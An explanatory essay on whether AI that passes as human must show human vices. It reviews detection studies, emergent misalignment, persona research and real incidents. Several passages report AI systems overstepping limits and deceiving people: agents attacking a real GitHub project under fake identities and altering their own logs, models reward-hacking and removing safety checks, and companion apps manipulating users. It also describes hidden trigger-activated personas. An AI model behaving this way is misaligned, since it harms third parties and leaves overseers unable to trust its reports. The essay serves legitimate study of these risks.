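Bouleimen and colleagues asked people to judge entire Reddit discussions instead of single replies. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rewrote real discussions comment by comment, keeping the number of users, the order of replies and roughly the length of each comment. The researchers prompted the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas or examples. Participants saw the real and artificial versions side by side and picked the one they thought was human.

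The 203 participants who passed the attention checks were right in 61 per cent of 1,205 judgements and mistook the AI discussion for the human one in the other 39 per cent. Bouleimen and colleagues note that this exceeds Turing's 30 per cent. But participants guessing between two discussions would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so these participants could tell the difference to some extent. They were right 66 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 56 per cent with Llama.

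The length of a discussion had no significant overall effect on participants' accuracy, although longer discussions should have given them more evidence. They did better with eight comments than with one, then fell back towards chance with 16, possibly because they lost concentration. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an experiment in which people discussed politics with bots and other people for four days at a time. They were still wrong 58 per cent of the time when they tried to say which accounts were bots.

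Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants how they had recognised the AI discussions, and analysed the answers of the 58 who did best. More than four-fifths mentioned style, which included formality and a lack of sarcasm, humour, slang or profanity. About one in seven mentioned excessive politeness. Roughly one in five mentioned conformity, meaning that the AI users lacked personality and agreed with one another too much. These judges did notice missing rudeness, but as one clue among many, and the AI users could have disagreed more without being rude.

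### Hedged praise

AI politeness can differ from human politeness in type as well as amount. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and three language models to give feedback on things like a friend's presentation. Each scenario specified how much the speaker had liked it, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both.

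Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener through hedges and indirect wording. When giving feedback on a performance, people hedged less if they had liked it, but the models kept hedging even when they had nothing bad to report. In a multiple-choice version of the task, people who wanted to be informative about a poor performance often chose "It was bad", while the models sometimes still chose a softer answer.

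Readers preferred the models' answers to the human ones in 66 per cent of comparisons, but they were not asked which answer a person had written. A classifier could separate human from AI answers with 83 per cent accuracy, so readers can like a style that also marks its author as a machine. To close this gap in style, a model would have to praise more warmly and criticise more plainly, neither of which requires malice.

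### Why software notices what people miss

A classifier has several advantages over a human judge. Its developers train it on thousands of replies labelled human or machine, usually from the same models and platform used in the test. Most human judges get little or no feedback and rely on their own ideas of how machines write. A classifier can also combine differences too small for a reader to notice, such as a slight shift in average word length. If 25 independent clues are each right 55 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 69 per cent of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice.

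A lack of hostility can expose a machine across many messages, but it is a weak clue in a single message or chat. Nudo and colleagues found that 5 per cent of people's replies were toxic. At that rate, if a machine's replies are never toxic, an observer who judges by toxicity alone would be right 52.5 per cent of the time from one reply and about 96 per cent of the time from fifty.

Software that can tell whether a person or an AI wrote one short reply, and is right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, must be using much more than the absence of open abuse. Newer systems may not need special training for this. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) claims that the most advanced language models can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a single text. An interrogator with such a tool could catch a machine quickly, and making the machine nastier would remove only one of the clues.

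These comparisons are also weak evidence of how much hostility a machine needs to show in conversation. Political arguments on X and Reddit are probably harsher than small talk between strangers, so a machine that is too mild for an election thread may seem normal in a chat. On the weak reading, a machine must be able to turn unpleasant when a person would. Nudo and colleagues show that some models can write hostile replies when their prompts contain hostile examples, but the models wrote only single short replies that nobody answered. A persistent interrogator would also test whether the machine loses its temper at a believable moment, how long it stays angry and whether it apologises afterwards.

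## Whether playing an unpleasant character changes the model

The argument from human vice also assumes that a trait the model displays becomes a disposition, but the ability to write a convincing insult does not by itself make a model dangerous. Someone can prompt a language model to play an unpleasant character, which leaves the numbers inside the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model on unpleasant behaviour, which changes those numbers for every later conversation. Researchers have found that training can have effects far beyond the training examples, though not with every kind of example.

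### How one model can write as many people

A model predicts text by many different people better if it takes account of who is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write before it had any post-training. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but it can write a devious character like David without sharing his motives.

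One way to picture this is as an average over possible characters. The model's prediction combines what each character would write next, weighted by how well that character fits the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next word | character, text)

Every line of a conversation changes the weight of each character the model might be playing. Suppose that a patient character starts with a weight of 98 per cent and a spiteful one with 2 per cent, and that the patient one sneers in 1 per cent of replies and the spiteful one in 30 per cent. After one sneer, the spiteful character's weight rises to 38 per cent, and after a second it reaches 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't require the model to contain an explicit list of characters, but the example shows how a conversation that starts to turn unpleasant can keep getting worse.

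Developers can make a rough assistant from such a model by putting the user's question after some sample conversations with a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then another helpful answer. Post-training makes this character the default. A persona prompt adds text that fits a different character better, such as the "chill" teenager that GPT-4.5 played in Jones and Bergen's tests. The next conversation starts from the default again unless someone copies that text into it.

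A model can also drift from its default character partway through a conversation. Anthropic describes research that mapped the internal activity of several open-weight models as a "persona space" and located the helpful assistant within it. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations could move a model away from that position and make it behave less like an assistant. A persistent interrogator might therefore get a model to adopt another character without a persona prompt, but that change would also end with the conversation.

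### What lies behind the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the character. They compare it to an improvising performer. If a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't pick one. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. Its character likewise takes shape as the conversation goes on. On this account, users who coax a chatbot into making threats haven't exposed its true self.

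Shanahan and colleagues still find the idea of deception useful for describing what a character does. They imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer, which lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user who played both buyers could detect this by regenerating the chatbot's replies several times. If the chatbot were just making things up, its answers would vary widely, whereas the dealer's lies would depend on what each buyer knew.

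They were writing about models without post-training, and they warned that the division between a model and its characters might start to break down after post-training. Marks and colleagues address the question for post-trained models. They think post-training refines one character, called the Assistant, and that people can predict much of what the system does by reasoning about the Assistant's preferences and beliefs as they would about a person's.

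Anthropic leaves open whether the model behind the Assistant has goals of its own, whereas Shanahan and colleagues deny that it does. One possibility is that an alien agent, nicknamed the shoggoth, plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other extreme, the model has no aims and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program. Between these, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to keep users engaged, so that the system as a whole pursued engagement even if none of its characters did. In a shorter version of the argument, Anthropic says it is confident that character selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is the whole explanation.

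The evidence is mixed on whether a hidden agent with constant aims lies behind the characters a model plays. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if the request were a line in a computer file, much as a model without post-training might. That counts against such an agent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences showed up even when it was writing the user's lines. Marks and colleagues had it complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal odds.

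A preference that comes from training can thus affect more than the character's own lines. How far such effects spread matters more for judging the danger than whether anyone is behind the character.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known demonstration of such spreading is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way may express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with the values that developers want a model to follow.

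Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model can become misaligned without training on flawed code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of the model on each set. They tested the copies with 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

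Models trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields became misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than blatant ones. In another experiment that mixed good and bad examples, a quarter of the health answers had to be wrong before misalignment appeared, and three-quarters of the code had to be insecure.

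In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open-weight models. They trained each one on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Medical training | Legal training | Security training |
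|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

After training on good answers in the same fields, no model gave misaligned answers more than about once in 240 attempts. This comparison shows that the bad content caused the change, rather than further training alone. The percentages don't describe everyday use, though, because the questions were designed to bring out bad behaviour.

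### The villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues investigated why training GPT-4o to give bad car advice could also lead it to suggest robbing a bank. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, of which only a few are active at once. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which made it malicious, and weakened them in the misaligned copies to see which restored good behaviour.

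Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had already learned to write such characters from human text, and that training strengthened one of them because this made the harmful training answers more probable. As a result, the model also took on the rest of that character's behaviour.

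This partly supports the argument from human vice, since the model's villains come from text about people. But strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, who would pass as human less easily than someone a bit short-tempered. The feature therefore provides little evidence about whether training a model to show ordinary pettiness would also cause worse behavior.

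Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. One feature in Gemma 3 normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models for which they report this check. The features they tested seem to help cause the misaligned behaviour, though only about a fifth of the promising candidates produced it.

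Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a simpler way to find a trait inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the trait's vector, v. They can steer the model by changing its activity h to h + αv as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. They can also use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present, without steering the model.

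Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) and for making things up. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts, examples in a conversation and training data could all raise or lower these traits through the same internal patterns. So a model playing an evil character and a model made evil by training may look partly alike inside. If someone removes the prompt, the model playing a character goes back to its default one, while the other still has the numbers that training changed.

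### Asking for the bad behaviour

Even in training, bad behaviour spreads much less if the examples include a reason for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first showed this with a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. But when the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

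They then put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three sets that cause emergent misalignment. One set contained insecure code, another contained cheating on tasks, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three, the sentence removed most of the wider malice, while the model still learned the narrow habit. The wording mattered, since with insecure code, a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws didn't work.

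The average over characters helps to explain this. Suppose a malicious programmer puts a flaw in half of all programs and a helpful one does so by accident in 1 per cent. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious rather than helpful by 50. If the prompt asks for a flaw, both programmers supply it, so the flaw is almost no evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising real bullying teaches bullying. They think it goes too far to treat all training as an update of this kind, but the comparison fits these results well.

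Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and a later prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back the malicious behavior. Tan and colleagues tested only training on example answers, so their results don't show whether the method works when a model learns from rewards.

The experiment with tastes also complicates the argument about vice. A fondness for bad recorder music harms nobody, yet training a model on it without the added sentence led to some misaligned answers, whereas training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model treated the odd preferences as a sign of bad intent. If so, giving a model a harmlessly eccentric personality could have unwelcome side effects.

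### Training a whole character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on generated answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. The answers were in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating assistant. Training on the evil answers made both models far more malicious than training on incorrect advice did. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so the malice did not come from damage to the models' abilities.

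Training on incorrect advice had almost no effect on malice in these experiments, although it had a large effect in Wang's and Vetter's experiments. Su and colleagues used a different judge and different training from both teams, so the size of the gap between the effects of evil characters and bad advice is uncertain. When they tested how well traits carried over from one field to another, sycophancy and fabrication scored higher than evil. Unpleasant traits are therefore not the only ones that spread, and excessive agreeableness may spread more easily.

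A trained character can also stay hidden. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil", and 500 harmless answers to the same questions without it. The models then showed the trait strongly with the trigger and stayed close to normal without it. Testers who didn't know the trigger could easily think such a model was well behaved.

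Training a model to play a character does not always change it so deeply. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined whether such training changes what a model internally treats as true. Models learned to play characters fluently with surprisingly little change of this kind, whereas emergent misalignment changed how they handled truth well beyond the harmful subject they had been trained on. A method called Open Character Training had an intermediate effect, which was deeper in the larger model. These measurements concern facts, so they don't conflict with Su and colleagues' findings about malice, but they show that two models can give similar performances after quite different internal changes.

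### How reliable the effect is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually mastered their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases developers could avoid the problem by stopping training early and still keep over 90 per cent of the task performance.

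That is hard to reconcile with Vetter and colleagues' results, since their four models were all much smaller and all became misaligned. Differences in training data and scoring may explain some of the conflict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. It tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect varied between questions. A model's internal activity before the harmful training helped predict how it would answer each question afterwards.

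Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can undo the damage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery at first, but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then well behaved again. Quick recovery in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a trained disposition is shallow.

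Early training on extra examples of well-behaved AI didn't prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training text differed in its coverage of AI behaviour, including one with these extra examples. All four became misaligned after each of three harmful training sets. It is uncertain whether the newest commercial systems are as easy to change, since even Vetter and colleagues' 2026 replication used models from 2024 and 2025.

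### Training a model to pass as human

None of these experiments trained a model only to pass as human, so none provides the evidence that the argument from human vice would need. A developer could try this by fine-tuning a model on human conversation, as Münker and colleagues did with replies from X. But none of the studies described here tested whether a model trained this way became more malicious or dishonest in other tasks.

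Human writing seems less likely to cause emergent misalignment than one might expect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written material, including faulty maths solutions and insecure code from real projects. Excluding models that had started to produce garbled text, they found that fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned and that the toxic persona was not very active. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content did after a language model had turned it into instructions and answers.

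Human conversation may be fairly safe for a machine to learn from if the phrasing of model-written text causes the spread, but it could be risky if the question-and-answer form does, since a nasty reply to a stranger also has that form. If phrasing is the cause, developers would also have reason to be careful with transcripts of a model playing a spiteful character. The performance ends with the conversation, but training a later model on the transcript could give that model a spiteful disposition.

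Training on human text can still have unwelcome effects. After training on ordinary Python code written by human programmers, one of Wang and colleagues' models advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". This is closer to everyday pettiness than to a plan to rule the world, although 8 per cent of the model's answers were incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised the average and maximum toxicity of its responses to harmful prompts.

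Training a model on thousands of examples in which it falsely claims to be human could also make it less honest elsewhere. Marks and colleagues make a similar prediction about an assistant that must keep its instructions secret. They predict that training it to say it has no instructions would make it more willing to lie in general, and they recommend training it to say it can't reveal them. Inoculation might prevent this by stating in every example that the model is playing a game, but a developer who wanted the model to pass as human without any prompt would probably leave that statement out.

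A developer could also reward the model whenever it fooled an interrogator. In the nearest experiment, a model related to OpenAI's o3-mini earned rewards for programming tasks from a grader that failed to detect cheating. By the end of training it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers from it on their 44 prompts. But it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to claim results from tools it couldn't use, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its task. If rewards for fooling interrogators worked similarly, they could make a model more deceptive without making it ruder, and a test for hostility would not detect the change.

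## Whether such traits make AI systems more dangerous or harder to oversee

The deceit in a Turing test harms nobody, because the interrogator has agreed to play. Outside the test, AI systems now deal with people who have made no such agreement, and some systems have lied to strangers, manipulated them or pressured them. These cases are a rough test of the claim that human vices make AI more dangerous. Most of them involve deceit, the one unappealing trait that a Turing test requires.

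### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is for people who want to hear arguments against an opinion they hold. They can award a mark called a delta to a commenter who changes their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments there over roughly four months and counted the deltas. The researchers didn't tell the other users, although the forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

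The forum's moderators made the experiment public. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reports that the comments were written as if by people including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate language model had guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who started each discussion, so that the comments could be tailored to appeal to that person.

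These lies go far beyond denying that one is a machine, but few of the invented people were nasty. A survivor's story is persuasive because readers feel for him and hesitate to question him. The moderators found one comment that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths, but their other examples rely mostly on sympathy or on the authority of personal experience.

The experiment didn't require the model to have a lasting tendency to lie, either. The researchers said they checked every comment by hand before it could do harm, so people approved each false identity. Anyone willing to do the same can deceive a forum with a model that is honest in all its other work, because the model only has to display such traits to cause this kind of harm.

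How much harm the experiment did is uncertain. University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) mentions the researchers' claim that the bots were up to six times as persuasive as human users. That figure has not been peer reviewed, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that, according to the researchers' university, they decided not to publish. The experiment had no comparison group of accounts that disclosed they were AI, so it can't show how much of the bots' success came from passing as human and how much from well-written arguments.

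The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks to users minimal. The moderators saw harm to the forum itself, because its members can no longer assume that the person confiding in them exists. The moderators had learned of the accounts only when the researchers wrote to them. But Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

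### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Users know the chatbot is an AI, so passing as human can't explain any harm it does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Of the 200 replies collected from each app, 59 per cent were manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, produced none. The headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

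To test whether the tactics work, a second study by De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table covers a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply.

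| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | not measured |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4% |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 33% |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 11% |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6% |
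| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 21% |

The mildest reply, which worked by arousing curiosity, kept people in the conversation longest and annoyed the fewest. Replies that pretended to grab the user's arm and replies that begged drew the most protests, such as "Are you threatening me?", though polite answers to both were still more common. In the final experiment, coercive and needy language also made people feel the most manipulated and the most inclined to quit the app. Such unpleasant behaviour is partly self-defeating, because some people notice it and push back.

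Enjoyment didn't explain why any of the tactics kept people talking. Three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and over 40 per cent did so politely, as if they might hurt Jessie's feelings. The delay was short and participants had only just met the chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about people who have used an app for months. But every participant knew that Jessie was an AI, so the study does show that labelling a chatbot as an AI doesn't protect users from pleasant manipulation.

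If greed plays a part in the manipulative replies, it is the companies' greed. The five apps with such replies all sold premium extras, and three also carried advertising, so they earned more when people stayed longer. Flourish sold no extras and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to serve some social purpose. But Flourish also differs in its subject and users. The audit can't show whether the other developers asked for clingy replies, unintentionally rewarded them, or left in place what the models had learned from romantic fiction.

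### Charm and apparent empathy

The Jessie experiment fits the view of Peter, Riemer and West (2025) that the main risk of human-like AI comes from its charm. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they call this "anthropomorphic seduction", meaning the pull of human qualities that a chatbot displays but does not have.

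In a shorter article, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) bring together research finding that language models now write more persuasively and with more apparent empathy than most people. The models can also infer a reader's beliefs and intentions from text and adapt to them. People trust the models enough to tell them very personal things, which makes adapting easier. A company could have a trusted AI companion casually recommend its products, and someone could use one to spread disinformation in much the same way on a large scale.

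Bad temper plays no part in this process and would probably disrupt it, because few people confide in someone who sneers at them. Jones and Bergen's persona experiments had already shown that a model can pass as human with an easy-going character. If Peter and colleagues are right, such a model is also more worrying than a bad-tempered one.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report two randomised studies in which 492 people had written conversations based on a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. On emotional subjects, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. Passing as human therefore made the AI's warmth more effective.

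A chatbot's charm can harm users even when nobody intends to exploit it. *Tool or Companion?*, a review of psychological harm from chatbots, warns that too much validation can reinforce delusions and distort a person's view of reality. It also links warm, personal design to emotional dependence. A chatbot that agrees with everything a disturbed user writes may be more dangerous to that user than a curt one.

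Still, Peter and colleagues reach their conclusion by combining separate findings about persuasion, empathy and role-play. They don't compare a charming system with an unpleasant one of equal ability. Companies have also released hundreds of charming assistants and very few hostile ones, so most recorded harm would involve charming assistants even if hostile ones did more damage per conversation.

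Deceit still has a role alongside charm in their account. They cite Anthropic research in which the company's Claude 3 model was most persuasive when it was free to make things up. A con artist likewise needs both a pleasant manner and a willingness to lie. The argument from human vice is right that deviousness is dangerous, but it leads people to expect a devious machine to be disagreeable too, and so to look for the wrong signs.

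### Agents that deceived strangers

In 2026, AI agents began to deceive without being instructed to, whereas on Reddit people had chosen to deceive. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the fullest account of such a case in August.

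AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the agents connected to the internet and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten runs involved the company's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

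In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review each other's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the agent then emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. After an outside developer tested some of its code in isolation and warned the maintainers, Mythos 5 opened a second false account and used it to vouch for the change. AISI adds that the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

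A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agent was actually trying to pass as human, to people who had never agreed to a test. But the maintainer didn't need to work out whether the writer was human, because malicious code is just as unacceptable from a person. Seeming human helps a deceiver less when people can check the work itself.

In other incidents that summer, agents also went beyond their task. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, compares the case with an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of OpenAI's agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated that attack in August 2026 and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In September, Reuters reported in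 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

### Whether the agents learned this from people

Mythos 5 used human methods. People have long invented supporters for themselves online, and the model's training data presumably includes many accounts of this. But using these methods doesn't imply that it shared the motives of the people who use them. AISI attributes the deception to the task. The agent kept searching for a way to solve a hard problem, and some of the ways it found involved fooling people.

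An error in the instructions made this worse by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going outside its limits. AISI doesn't think this explains everything, because the agent also went outside its limits in some runs where it had what it needed. But no part of the explanation depends on the agent having imitated a devious person.

Comparing models gives a further reason for doubt. Anthropic had models continue the transcript of the GitHub run from various points, many times and without a real internet connection. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models, including newer ones, did so in 0 to 13 per cent. All four learned from human writing, so Mythos 5's much higher rate must come from something that differs between the models, such as post-training.

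The difference may be smaller than it looks. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI found the newer Anthropic models more often wrote that they were probably in a test. They may have behaved well because they suspected this, and might behave differently when nothing suggests a test. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the replays, including the use of a Claude model to simulate the outside world.

Playing a part might still have contributed. The exercise asked the model to act as an attacker, and a text about breaking into computers is more likely to continue with an unscrupulous character. This fits one of Anthropic's results, in which the attack rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note a risk to real people. The edit may have made a scrupulous character more likely, though a model that simply reasons about consequences would also respond to the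 reminder.

AISI's edits had less effect. It made clear in the transcript that the target was a real person outside the exercise, but this didn't reduce the frequency of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. The model sometimes wrote that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. The results may differ because AISI supplied a fact about the target, while Anthropic put a concern about harm into the model's reasoning.

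The clearest resemblance to a human failing is in Mythos 5's mistakes. It often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, which would have made the attack harmless, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. People make excuses in the same one-sided way when they want to do something they shouldn't. AISI says this could be "motivated reasoning", but that confirming it would require more experiments and information about the model's training. A model could have learned such excuses from human text. Training that rewards finished tasks could also produce them, because a model that finds reasons to dismiss obstacles finishes more often than one that stops.

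METR's finding also suggests a motive other than human vice. A wish to understand a scorer has little to do with spite or greed, and it makes sense only for a system under evaluation. In these cases, the misconduct mostly helped the agents complete the task or raise their score. Agents with no human faults could still behave this way if developers rewarded success without checking how the agents achieved it.

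### A case that looks like spite

Anthropic describes an incident that comes closer to pettiness. An agent built with software called OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him, as a resentful person might.

Anthropic describes the article as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision. On that reading, the attack was a tactic and the appearance of wounded pride was incidental. The harm to the maintainer's reputation is real either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent using a tactic should stop once it can no longer succeed, whereas an agent with a grudge would continue after the decision was final and might follow the maintainer to other projects.

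Open hostility is easier for the people in charge to detect than polite deception. The maintainer knew at once that something had gone wrong. Software can also scan messages for abuse, although toxicity scores contain errors, but it would find no abuse to flag in a courteous email from an invented supporter.

None of these agents enriched itself, and the money at stake in the companion apps went to the apps' owners. These incidents therefore leave open Ronald and Sipper's question about what would motivate a machine to embezzle.

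### When a system's own reports are unreliable

A system that lies is harder to oversee because overseers often rely on what it reports. An agent may work for hours and then summarise what it did, and few people have time to check every step.

Suppose that an agent breaks its limits in 10 per cent of its tasks. If it always admits this, a clean report means that no violation occurred. If it admits nine violations out of ten, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it conceals nine out of ten, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. The agent breaks its limits equally often in all three cases, but in the last one its overseers need another source of evidence.

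AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with software and by hand. The alert didn't depend on anything the agent wrote about itself, but it came after the event, from general monitoring that nobody had designed to watch the exercise.

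Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. According to Punto Informatico, AISI warns that faulty reasoning makes this kind of monitoring harder because it can make harmful actions look harmless. A supervisor who reads that the target is part of a simulation may see no cause for alarm. This can mislead the supervisor as much as a lie would, even if the model has recorded its reasoning honestly.

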